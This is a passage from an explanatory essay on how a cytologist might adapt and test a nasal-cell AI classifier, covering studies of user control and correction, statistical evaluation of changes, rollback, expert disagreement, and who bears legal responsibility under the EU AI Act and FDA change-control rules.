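Both plans also assume that a general-purpose model can detect granules in a photograph of a nasal cell. The studies of written policies used comments, news reports, advertisements and social media posts, so they provide little evidence on whether it can. Before working on the wording, the cytologist could show the model 50 sharp images of cells and ask only whether each one contains granules. If the model is often wrong, a better definition of an eosinophil is unlikely to help.

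## How users judge whether a change has helped

Feeling in control of a classifier, changing its answers and improving them are different things. Suppose the model does recognise granules, and the cytologist starts using her written policy. On the next slide, several red neutrophils have the right label, so she concludes that the policy works. If the laboratory opened a better bottle of stain that morning, though, the policy may have changed nothing. A real change can also make the answers worse, as raising the threshold to 0.7 did.

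### Controls that do nothing

People can feel in control of a setting that doesn't work. *The illusion of control* (2018), by Vaccaro and colleagues, reports an interview study and an online study of controls for a social media feed, some of which behaved at random. People were more satisfied with their feed when they had a control, whether or not it worked. When the feed wasn't what they expected, they often blamed themselves. A cytologist whose policy had no effect on the classifier might likewise blame her wording.

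In an earlier study, a slider that supposedly selected tweets by popularity but actually shuffled them raised satisfaction by about 1 point on a seven-point scale, according to *Placebo Effect of Control Settings in Feeds Are Not Always Strong* (Hsu, Koshy, Vaccaro and colleagues, 2025). The team tried to reproduce the effect with 762 American adults, who each browsed a feed for 60 seconds. Some had a working slider, some a placebo slider, some a button that only swapped the first two threads, and some no control. The largest difference in satisfaction between any two groups was equivalent to 0.13 points on the original scale. Only about 30% of the people with a slider used it. Using the placebo slider raised the estimated chance of feeling in control from 8% to 12%.

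The original slider may have been useful even when it was random, because people in that study saw ten posts at a time and moving the slider brought up new ones. People in the later study could keep scrolling instead. Klusowski, Small and Simmons (2021) give a more general reason for doubt. Their 17 experiments with 10,825 people found that having a choice rarely created an illusion of control.

People may therefore be hard to fool when they can see the result at once. Hsu and colleagues did not test settings with delayed or invisible effects, which changes to a classifier often have. If the vendor retrains the model a month after the cytologist corrects it, she can't easily connect her correction to any change in how the model behaves.

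Users' answers about whether they feel in control are also ambiguous. In follow-up experiments with Twitter users, people who had a slider and didn't use it felt more in control than people without one, but they didn't enjoy the feed more. Hsu and colleagues suggest that by "in control" these people may have meant that they could act, while those who used the slider meant that they had changed the feed.

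### Algorithms that people may adjust

Algorithm aversion is people's reluctance to use an algorithm once they know it makes mistakes, even if it does better than they do. *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2016) tested whether giving people a little control would reduce this reluctance. Participants used nine facts about each student to predict how school students had ranked on a maths test. They could use their own forecasts or those of a statistical model, which they knew was off by 17.5 percentiles on average. The first study had 288 participants and the second had 816.

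| Changes allowed to the model's forecasts | Chose the model, first study | Chose the model, second study |
|---|---|---|
| None | 32% | 47% |
| Replace 10 of the 20 forecasts | 73% | – |
| Adjust each by up to 10 percentiles | 76% | 71% |
| Adjust each by up to 5 percentiles | – | 71% |
| Adjust each by up to 2 percentiles | – | 68% |

The amount of control made hardly any difference, as long as people had some. People who could adjust the model also made better forecasts, mainly because more of them used it.

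A third study, with 818 participants, made everyone use the model for the first ten forecasts, to separate the effect of adjusting it from the benefit of using it. People who could adjust the model freely were more satisfied than those who couldn't adjust it, but their errors were significantly larger. People who could adjust it by up to 10 percentiles were just as satisfied as those who could adjust it freely, and their errors were about as small as the model's own. Being able to adjust the model also raised people's confidence in it relative to their confidence in themselves, although nobody had improved it.

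These adjustments were closer to overrides than to customisation, because each affected a single forecast. The participants also had no information that the model lacked, whereas the cytologist knows how the stain affects neutrophils. Dietvorst and colleagues acknowledge that larger adjustments may help when users have such information. Still, a vendor could please customers by adding a slider that doesn't make the classifier more accurate, so staff satisfaction at the clinic isn't good evidence of better cell counts.

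### Whether people give good corrections

Some ways of customising a classifier depend on the user's corrections, which could be less accurate if early impressions affect later judgements. Pesenti and colleagues tested this with 713 people in two experiments based on explanatory interactive learning, in which users correct a model's explanations. Participants saw blurred photographs, each with a box that supposedly showed where a classifier had found a face. They had six seconds to confirm the box or drag it to the right place. The classifier was fictitious, so the researchers could decide when it made mistakes.

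In the first experiment, 359 people checked 40 images. The share of the model's boxes that were correct rose from 40% in the first half to 80% in the second for one group, fell from 80% to 40% for another, and stayed at 60% for a third. The participants' own boxes covered about 76% of the true face area on average, and this was almost the same in every group. The order of the errors had its clearest effect on difficult images where the model's box was wrong. On these images, the boxes of people who had seen most of the errors early overlapped the model's by 19%, compared with 24% in the other groups.

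In the second experiment, 354 people completed two sessions. In the first, different groups saw a good, middling or poor model. Everyone then waited five seconds while the software supposedly updated the model with users' feedback. In the second session, all the groups saw the same boxes. The groups' corrections were again about equally accurate, at 78%, and the groups trusted the model about equally. Pesenti and colleagues suggest that people may reset their expectations when they hear that a model has been updated.

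The same paper reports that earlier studies were less reassuring. Nourani and colleagues (2021) found that people who saw a system succeed early relied on it too much and made more mistakes, while those who saw it fail early underestimated it. But their participants chose which cases to inspect and couldn't correct the system. Honeycutt and colleagues (2020) let people correct the model and found no order effects across sessions, but making corrections lowered people's trust in the model and their estimate of its accuracy. Dietvorst and colleagues found the opposite. Perhaps people notice mistakes more when they are searching for them, but accept them more easily when they are allowed to adjust a forecast.

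Pesenti and colleagues chose faces because finding them takes little specialist knowledge. Each photograph also had one correct answer. Even so, accuracy in the first experiment fell from 88% on easy images to 62% on difficult ones. Judging a blurred red cell, by contrast, takes training, and two trained people may disagree about it. The experiments used no real classifier, so they can't show whether the corrections would have improved one.

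### What people check

*Grounding Interactive Machine Learning Tool Design in How Non-Experts Actually Build Models* (Yang, Suh and colleagues, 2018) draws on interviews with 14 people who were building models without formal training in machine learning and 10 professional consultants, and on a survey of another 98 non-experts. Almost all the non-experts treated percentage accuracy as the only measure of success. Some put a model into use once its accuracy "looked good". None mentioned checking whether a model would work on new data, and none of those interviewed doubted that their models were valid. When a model fell short, some changed the goal instead of trying to improve the model.

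Most of these people were software engineers, and only one survey respondent couldn't program, so programming skill evidently doesn't prevent these mistakes. A cytologist may be more careful about evidence than a hobbyist, but accuracy could mislead her too. The threshold of 0.7 raises the classifier's accuracy from 94% to 95.5%, but makes the results worse by her own weighting of the classifier's errors.

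Non-experts also tended to choose test cases only from the category they wanted to find. A classifier that labelled every cell an eosinophil would pass a test made up entirely of eosinophils. If the cytologist tested only the red neutrophils that had annoyed her, a classifier that never labelled anything an eosinophil would pass. Yang and colleagues propose a tool that would have users choose test cases before training and warn them if the selection was one-sided.

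Experts can struggle with evaluation even when developers help them. *Key Considerations for Domain Expert Involvement in LLM Design and Evaluation* (Szymanski, Anuyah and colleagues, 2026) describes a researcher's 12 weeks with a university team building a chatbot that advised lecturers on teaching. Teaching specialists helped write the criteria that a second language model would use to score the chatbot's answers. The specialists often lost track of whether they were judging the chatbot or the criteria. They also couldn't change a criterion and immediately see new scores, so they made only small edits to the wording.

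The team then asked the specialists to score the chatbot's answers themselves, but they found this too tedious because they had to read whole conversations, decide which criteria applied and justify each rating. The developers and the second language model took over the scoring, though the model's scores could shift when someone added to its instructions. This evidence comes from only one team, whose chatbot wrote advice instead of choosing categories. Labelling a cell is much quicker than assessing a conversation, but the clinic should still keep the check short enough for the cytologist to do it herself.

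Even a correctly understood heatmap only shows how the model reached one answer, and the cytologist needs to know how many answers are right. The change may seem to have worked if a heatmap that used to cover the whole cell now picks out the granules. Xuan and colleagues found that people who had read too much into one explanation didn't reliably correct themselves when they received others. In a study with 316 people, a chatbot that pointed out what an explanation couldn't show did help.

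### Thirty new cells

She should test the change on held-out cells, which are cells she didn't use to design it. If she wrote her policy while looking at 40 neutrophils, its success on those 40 is weak evidence that it will work on the next batch. The new cells should come from several slides, because cells on one slide share the same stain and often the same faults.

Suppose she picks 30 red cells at random from new slides, and the changed classifier labels 27 correctly. That is 90%, but another 30 cells might have given a different result. If the true accuracy is q, the share of correct labels in samples of 30 varies around q with a standard deviation of √(q(1 − q)/30). About 95% of samples fall within 1.96 standard deviations of q. The values of q compatible with her result are therefore those for which

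|0.90 − q| ≤ 1.96 × √(q(1 − q)/30).

If a user checks 30 cells and finds 27 labelled correctly, the 95% confidence interval for the classifier's accuracy runs from about 74% to 97%. With 270 correct labels out of 300, it would be 86% to 93%. A user who checks only 30 cells can therefore spot a disastrous change but can't tell a good classifier from a mediocre one.

Small samples are even less useful for finding missed eosinophils. If the cytologist checked 30 of the 880 cells that the classifier had labelled as something else, she would have about a 50% chance of finding none of the 20 eosinophils it had missed.

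### Comparing before and after

To find out whether the change helped, she also has to run the old version on the same 30 cells. Suppose it labels 24 correctly. The new version seems to be 10 percentage points better, but the two agree on most cells, and those can't show which is better. The difference comes from five cells, where the change corrected four labels and introduced one error.

If the change were equally likely to fix or break a cell, the five results would be like five coin tosses. Of the 32 possible sequences, 6 have at least four heads and another 6 have at least four tails, so a split at least as uneven as four to one would happen by chance 12 times in 32. This gives a p-value of 0.375, and researchers usually want one below 0.05 before they rule out chance. That would take six fixed cells if none were broken (p = 0.031), or eight if one were broken (p = 0.039). The change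 may still have helped, but she needs more cells to tell.

She can get them without labelling a whole batch. The software runs both versions on 1,000 new cells and shows her only those whose labels differ, in random order and without saying which version gave which label. If the new batch resembles the first one, the threshold and the stain rule would give these results:

| Change | Cells to check | Fixed | Broken | p-value | Accuracy | Cost (miss = 3) |
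|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | – | – | 94.0% | 100 |
| Threshold of 0.7 | 35 | 25 | 10 | 0.017 | 95.5% | 105 |
| Rule on stain batch and score | 30 | 24 | 6 | 0.001 | 95.8% | 94 |

Both changes correct more classifications than they make wrong, by a margin that chance would seldom produce. However, the new errors are missed eosinophils, which count three times as much, so only the rule lowers the weighted error total. A low p-value shows that a difference is probably real, but the clinic still has to decide whether it is worth having.

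This comparison cannot detect mistakes that both versions make, such as the 20 eosinophils that neither finds. The held-out cells also become a less reliable test with repeated use. If a useless change has a 5% chance of passing the test by luck, and the cytologist tries 20 such changes, the chance that at least one passes is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%. She should save a fresh batch of cells to test the version she finally chooses.

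### Undoing a change

The clinic can compare versions or undo a change only if it has saved the old version. If it changed a threshold, rule or written policy, it needs only the previous setting or text. A retrained network requires saving the old weights and preferably the training examples, so that someone can remove bad examples and retrain. A clinic that rents its classifier depends on the vendor to keep earlier versions available. The software engineers whom Yang and colleagues studied considered version-tracking tools essential, but a cytologist may never have used one.

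Changes are easier to undo when they are made one at a time. The consultants in the same study altered a single component in each round, "so when it breaks you know why". Suppose the cytologist raises the threshold in March, adds the stain rule in April and finds in May that recall has fallen. If she undoes only the threshold change, she has to test the old threshold with the new rule, because the clinic has never used that combination.

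Restoring the old version doesn't correct labels the new one has already produced. The software should record which version labelled each cell, so the clinic can rerun the affected images and check any reports based on them. The consultants also watched a model closely for weeks after it went into use. During that period, the clinic could run both versions and use only the old one's answers until the cytologist has checked enough of the differences between them.

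### When experts disagree

All these calculations depend on the cytologist's labels being correct. Suppose a colleague labels the same 30 cells and disagrees with her about three. By his labels, the classifier got all 30 right if those are the three it got wrong by hers, but only 24 if they are among the 27 it got right. The comparison between versions is even more sensitive to disagreement. If they disagree about two of the four cells that the change fixed by her labels, then by his labels it fixed two cells and broke three.

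High overall agreement can hide frequent disagreement about a rare category. Suppose two cytologists each label 100 of the same 1,000 cells as eosinophils, and their labels match on 900 of the 1,000. They agree on only 50 eosinophils, and each labels another 50 that the other rejects. Cohen's kappa, a common measure of agreement, corrects for agreement by chance. Two people who each picked 10% of the cells at random would agree on 0.1² + 0.9² = 82% of them, so kappa is (0.90 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) = 0.44, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance.

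The cytologists should label the cells separately, without seeing the classifier's answers. In the first study by Dietvorst and colleagues, people who saw the model's forecast before making their own ended up 8 percentiles away from it on average, compared with 19 for people who hadn't seen it. If both cytologists saw "eosinophil" on the screen first, they might agree mainly because they had both followed the classifier.

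They can then discuss the disputed cells. Some disagreements will be slips, which they can correct. Others will concern cells too blurred for anyone to judge, and the clinic can count those separately instead of forcing a label. One consultant whom Yang and colleagues interviewed saw such cases as a warning that the categories may be flawed, because if people can't tell two categories apart, the distinction is too fine for a model to learn.

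The remaining disagreements may come from different definitions. One cytologist might count a damaged eosinophil that has lost most of its granules, for example, while the other doesn't. Testing more cells won't settle this, and a majority vote among three colleagues would only hide it. In the study by Szymanski and colleagues, the specialists clarified the wording of their criteria when their judgements differed from the automatic scores. The clinic could likewise write down whether damaged cells count, relabel the test cells and repeat the comparison. If the cytologists still can't agree, the clinic can report the result under each definition, because a change that brings the classifier closer to one cytologist's judgement may take it further from the other's.

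## Who is legally responsible for a customised classifier

Two cytologists may agree that a change has improved the classifier and still not be legally free to make it. Before a medical device goes on sale, its maker normally has to show that a specific version works for a specific purpose. A clinic that changes the device may take over the maker's duties, so the law has to distinguish using a system from changing it, and much customisation is near the boundary between the two. These duties cover testing, documents and certificates. Separate liability law mostly determines who compensates a patient harmed by a wrong cell count.

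### Providers, deployers and substantial modifications

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, assigns duties by role. The European Commission's *Article 3* defines a provider as whoever develops an AI system, or has one developed, and puts it on the market or into service under their own name. A deployer is whoever uses a system under their own authority, other than for private purposes. The vendor of the nasal-cell classifier is its provider, and the clinic is a deployer.

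The heaviest duties apply only to high-risk systems, such as those used in recruitment, policing and certain regulated products. Comment filters and birdsong classifiers are not usually high-risk, so moderators and ecologists can customise theirs without taking on these duties. The cytologist may take them on, because software that analyses cells taken from a patient is normally an in vitro diagnostic device, which is high-risk if EU law requires an outside body to assess it. According to Taylor Wessing's *Update AI-enabled medical devices and IVDs confirmed as high risk*, only a narrow group of devices, which makers may certify themselves, can fall outside the high-risk category.

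The provider of a high-risk system must carry out a conformity assessment, which demonstrates that the system meets the Act's requirements on matters such as accuracy, record-keeping and human oversight. A later change is a "substantial modification" if it meets three conditions:

1. It comes after the system has gone on the market or into service.
2. The provider did not foresee or plan it in the initial conformity assessment.
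3. It affects the system's compliance with the requirements, or it changes the purpose for which the provider assessed the system.

A change that stays within the provider's plan therefore doesn't count as a substantial modification, even if it noticeably alters the answers. An unplanned change counts only if it affects the system's compliance or changes its purpose. The word "affects" is difficult to interpret because the European Commission's *Recital 128*, part of the Act's explanatory preamble, refers more broadly to changes that "may affect" compliance. Recitals help courts interpret the articles but cannot override them. White & Case's *EU AI Act Handbook* (2025) lists substantial modification among the core concepts that the Act either leaves undefined or defines in a way that raises as many questions as it answers.

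Under the European Commission's *Article 25*, a deployer becomes the provider if it puts its own name on a high-risk system, substantially modifies one, or gives an ordinary system a new purpose that makes it high-risk. The clinic would then need technical documentation, a quality management system and a new conformity assessment. Keeping the modified version in-house would not remove the need for the assessment, because the European Commission's *Article 43* requires it even when the current deployer is the only user.

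The vendor would no longer be the provider of that system, but it would have to help the clinic. Under amendments made in 2026, this includes supplying technical documentation, disclosing known limitations and ways the system fails, and giving access for testing. A vendor can avoid these duties by stating clearly that nobody may change its system into a high-risk one. That exception doesn't seem to apply to a classifier that was high-risk from the start. The vendor may still protect its trade secrets, so the clinic can't count on seeing the weights.

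### What applies in December 2026

Most of these rules are not yet in force for the clinic. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) postponed them because technical standards and national authorities were not ready in time. It took effect on 27 July 2026, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*.

Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up copy of the law, gives the new dates. The rules for high-risk uses such as recruitment apply from 2 December 2027. Those for AI in regulated products, including diagnostic devices, apply from 2 August 2028, a year later than originally planned. The delay covers the articles on oversight, accuracy and changes of role. It does not cover Article 43, but that article has no effect until the rules for classifying systems as high-risk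 apply.

The Act also exempts classifiers that the vendor puts on the market before August 2028, unless their design changes significantly after that date. According to a recital, a significant design change means much the same as a substantial modification. A clinic that retrained one of these classifiers in 2029 might therefore both bring it under the Act and become its provider. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 even if their design has not changed, which could matter to a public hospital.

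The European Commission may also reduce the duties before they apply. By August 2027 it has to specify where existing product law protects people equally well, so that it can limit the overlapping parts of the AI Act.

Meanwhile, the clinic must still follow the EU's 2017 regulation on in vitro diagnostic devices. Anyone who modifies a device already on the market in a way that may affect its compliance with that regulation takes on the manufacturer's obligations. Devices that health institutions make and use themselves must meet a separate set of conditions. The four acts below therefore test how the AI Act will work, and do not fully cover what the clinic may do today.

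### Changes agreed in advance in the United States

American law starts from a similar position. The maker of a cleared device generally needs a new clearance for a change that could significantly affect its safety or effectiveness. This rule suits AI badly, because developers can improve a model many times a year. In December 2022 Congress therefore gave the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) explicit power to approve a predetermined change control plan together with the device. The maker can then make the planned changes without a new submission.

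FDA guidance issued in December 2024 divides a maker's plan for changing a device into three parts. The first describes the specific changes planned, which should generally keep the device within its intended use. The second is a protocol for collecting data, retraining, testing and releasing each update. The third assesses the benefits and risks of the changes, including how they might interact.

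For the nasal-cell classifier, a plan might allow the vendor to retrain the last layer on at least 500 locally labelled cells. The vendor would then test the retrained classifier on a separate set containing at least 400 eosinophils, and could release it only if precision rose and recall stayed at 80% or above. Otherwise, the clinic would keep the old version. The vendor would have to go back to the FDA to lower the recall limit later.

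Plans can cover changes made for a single site. Under the guidance, makers should state whether an update will be the same on every device or vary with site or user characteristics, and whether it will be automatic or manual. But the plan is the maker's, and it does not give a clinic general permission to retrain the device by its own method. A maker could presumably design a plan in which the cytologist labels the cells and starts the training, provided that the maker's protocol governs what happens next.

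If the clinic customised the classifier on its own, it would risk becoming a "remanufacturer", the term in American rules for anyone who significantly changes a finished device's performance, safety specifications or intended use. The cytologist may still use any adjustable setting that the FDA cleared as part of the device, because doing so does not change the device.

### Overriding one cell

The AI Act clearly settles only one of the four acts, overriding a single output. Article 14 requires providers to design high-risk systems so that the people overseeing them can "disregard, override or reverse the output" in any particular situation. The cytologist who relabels a red neutrophil is using the classifier in a way the Act provides for. The clinic must assign oversight to someone with the necessary competence, training and authority.

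Article 14 doesn't require the system to learn from the correction. The law guarantees only one way to change a classifier's results, which is to correct them individually, and this doesn't affect later results.

Responsibility is more complicated if the vendor uses the cytologist's overrides for training. If a system continues to learn, Article 15 requires its provider to limit feedback loops, in which biased outputs influence later inputs. Suppose the cytologist checks only the 120 cells labelled as eosinophils and corrects the 40 mistakes. The log now labels 80 cells as eosinophils, all correctly, and 920 as other cells. Twenty of the 920 are eosinophils that the classifier missed and nobody checked. A model retrained on the whole log would learn from these 20 examples that such cells are not eosinophils, and might miss more of them. The vendor has the duty to prevent this. It could, for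 example, train only on cells that a person has checked, and have a person check a random sample of the 880 cells that the classifier did not label as eosinophils.

### Moving a threshold

Suppose the vendor's software has a slider that sets the threshold for eosinophils between 0.4 and 0.8, and the clinic moves it from the default to 0.7. If the vendor's conformity assessment covered that whole range, the clinic is fairly clearly just using the product, because the vendor foresaw the change and it is therefore not a substantial modification.

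It is unclear who is responsible if the vendor offered a range of settings but assessed only the default. In *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act*, Schnurr (2026) discusses a very similar case, in which a company's personnel department uses the vendor's own settings to lower the cut-off for shortlisting job applicants. He notes that this may change the risks even though the code and training data stay the same, and he treats the question as open.

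The permissive reading holds that a vendor that builds a slider must expect customers to move it. Schnurr leans this way in his recommendations, which would generally leave routine changes outside the rules on substantial modification. His paper belongs to a series from the think tank CERRE that received support or input from members including Apple and Microsoft, and companies like these would benefit from a narrow definition. The strict reading relies on "may affect" in Recital 128 and on the Act's requirement that providers declare a system's accuracy in the instructions for use. At 0.7, the classifier finds 70% of the eosinophils instead of 80%. If the instructions state 80%, the clinic is no longer running the system they describe.

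Small changes can also add up, as they would if the clinic raised the threshold by 0.02 ten times. An earlier draft reproduced by Digital Policy Alert defined a substantial modification as "a modification or a series of modifications", whereas the final text refers only to "a change". This could mean that lawmakers decided not to add up small steps, or that they had no need to mention a series because the total distance from the assessed version is itself a change. Schnurr suggests that regulators periodically check whether minor updates have together become substantial, but acknowledges that this would add to the cost of compliance.

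### Retraining on local slides

Retraining is more likely to make the clinic a provider, but the outcome depends on who does it and what the vendor planned. If the vendor retrains the classifier on the clinic's slides and releases the new version, the vendor remains the provider. If the clinic retrains its own copy by a method the vendor never assessed, the change was not foreseen, and the clinic's status then depends on whether the change affects compliance.

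"Affects" can be read in two ways. It could cover any appreciable difference in accuracy, for better or worse, or only new or greater risks. The wording favours the first reading, since "affected" does not mean "worsened". The European Commission's general guide to product rules supports the second, because its test, as Schnurr reports, is whether the nature of the hazard has changed or the level of risk has increased. Under the second reading, a retrained classifier that made fewer mistakes of every kind might not be a substantial modification. But the clinic would need good evidence that nothing had become worse, including for rare types of cell.

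A retraining button that the vendor supplies and the clinic presses falls between these two cases. Under Article 43, changes to a system that continues to learn are not substantial modifications if the provider determined them in advance and documented them. Recital 128 describes such learning as the system "automatically adapting" how it carries out its functions. On a narrow reading, the exemption doesn't apply when a cytologist labels 200 cells and starts the training, because that change is deliberate. The clinic can reply that it doesn't need the exemption, because Article 3's definition of a substantial modification already excludes anything the provider foresaw or planned. The clinic's argument seems better, provided the plan limited the data and the results and the clinic kept to those limits.

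The clinic should at least be able to find out what the vendor planned, since the instructions for use must list any predetermined changes. Hogan Lovells' *Conformity assessment of continuously learning AI-based medical devices in the EU* argues that the AI Act and EU device law together leave it unclear which assessment rules apply to medical devices that keep learning. Schnurr considers even routine retraining on fresh data of the same kind borderline, because performance may shift between groups of people. In June 2026 he was still waiting for the Commission's guidelines on substantial modification.

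### Rewriting a written policy

The AI Act does not refer to written policies like those the cytologist drafted for a vision-language model. A policy can be seen as a setting or as part of the system, and the two views lead to different results.

Suppose the vendor adds such a model to its product, with a box in which customers describe what counts as an eosinophil. Rewriting the description resembles moving the slider to another permitted value, except that the vendor can test a threshold at every step from 0.4 to 0.8 but can't test every sentence a customer might type. In He and Brandt's experiment, reordering a codebook changed about a fifth of a model's answers, so the vendor can assume little about untested wording. Providing the box therefore isn't strong evidence that the vendor foresaw a particular policy. Schnurr's list of changes that may alter a system's risks includes revised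 system prompts that unlock new capabilities. A sentence about blurred cells probably wouldn't do that, but an instruction to diagnose allergies might.

If the clinic instead rents a general-purpose model not sold for medical use and writes the policy itself, the important legal step is its decision to use the model for diagnosis. Under Article 25, a deployer that gives a general-purpose system a high-risk purpose becomes its provider. Schnurr applies this to a company that connects a general language model to a template for ranking job applicants, which makes the company a provider even though the model itself is unchanged. The clinic would be in much the same position if its new tool required outside assessment as a medical device. It would then be changing its own system as a provider each time it revised the policy, and would have to decide whether the change was substantial.

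The boundary is less clear when people use a general assistant informally. Schnurr gives the example of personnel staff who rank applicants themselves but ask an assistant to summarise CVs. He warns that a low threshold would turn many ordinary users into providers of high-risk systems. The same question arises when a cytologist occasionally asks a chatbot about a puzzling cell.

The clinic would not, however, become the provider of the underlying model. According to CMS's *General-purpose AI models*, that requires a significant change in the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. Orrick's *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025) discusses a test under which a modification creates a new model if it uses about a third as much computing power as the original training did. Rewriting a policy involves no training, so it would not meet that test.

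### Local versions or one tested version

The legal uncertainty reflects a disagreement about whether clinics should adapt classifiers at all. The argument for adaptation starts from the vendor having tested the classifier elsewhere. The vendor may have measured its precision correctly on its own slides, but on this clinic's slides it is 67%. If the clinic leaves the classifier unchanged, it keeps the certificate, but the classifier will still make the 40 false calls. The vendor may also have little reason to fix a problem that affects one customer's stain.

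Strict rules may also lead people to make adjustments that no one else can see. If the clinic cannot afford a conformity assessment, the cytologist may use what she knows about red neutrophils to discount every third eosinophil in her head, leaving no version number, test result or other record for a colleague to check. Schnurr makes a related point that companies may stop improving their systems if every improvement could bring new obligations.

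A certificate is useful only if it describes the version of the classifier the clinic is using. If 50 clinics each retrain the classifier four times a year, the vendor has 200 new versions a year to consider when it discovers a fault, and a warning from one clinic may not apply to the others. This makes the Act's requirements for logs, monitoring and corrective action harder to meet.

Local testing is also weakest for rare cell types, where the danger is greatest. If 2 in every 1,000 cells are mast cells, which can indicate allergy, a clinic that tests its new version on 1,000 cells will see about two of them. With so few, the clinic might not notice if retraining ruined the classifier's ability to recognise them. A vendor with a million labelled cells would have about 2,000 mast cells to test on.

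Local changes can also mislead people who didn't make them. Raising the threshold lowers the classifier's eosinophil count for the clinic's batch from 120 to 85. If the clinic did this between a patient's two visits, a doctor comparing the counts might credit the drop to a new nasal spray. A change can also cause errors in other software that uses the output. Schnurr describes a hospital where a vendor updates a program that estimates patients' risk before surgery. The update makes the estimates more accurate for elderly patients. But a second program uses them to decide when to raise an alarm on the ward, and its developers tested it with the old estimates. Its alarms may therefore become less reliable, even though the second program hasn't changed.

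These objections apply less to a procedure that the vendor has tested in advance than to changes that nobody records or tests. The vendor could supply a shared test set with plenty of rare cells, set a minimum recall for each type, put a version number on every report and keep the old version ready. The cytologist would label cells from her own slides, adding knowledge that only she has. This resembles an American plan with local updates, and Articles 3 and 43 leave room for it in Europe.

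Under this arrangement, the cytologist could make only the kinds of change that the vendor had thought of, and a procedure tested at ten clinics may fail at an eleventh with an unusual stain. It also costs the vendor more at the start. Schnurr observes that providers can choose how broadly to define the initial assessment, which determines who bears the cost of later changes. A vendor that assesses only one fixed version saves money, but each clinic with an unusual stain must then put up with the errors, persuade the vendor to act or risk becoming a provider itself.
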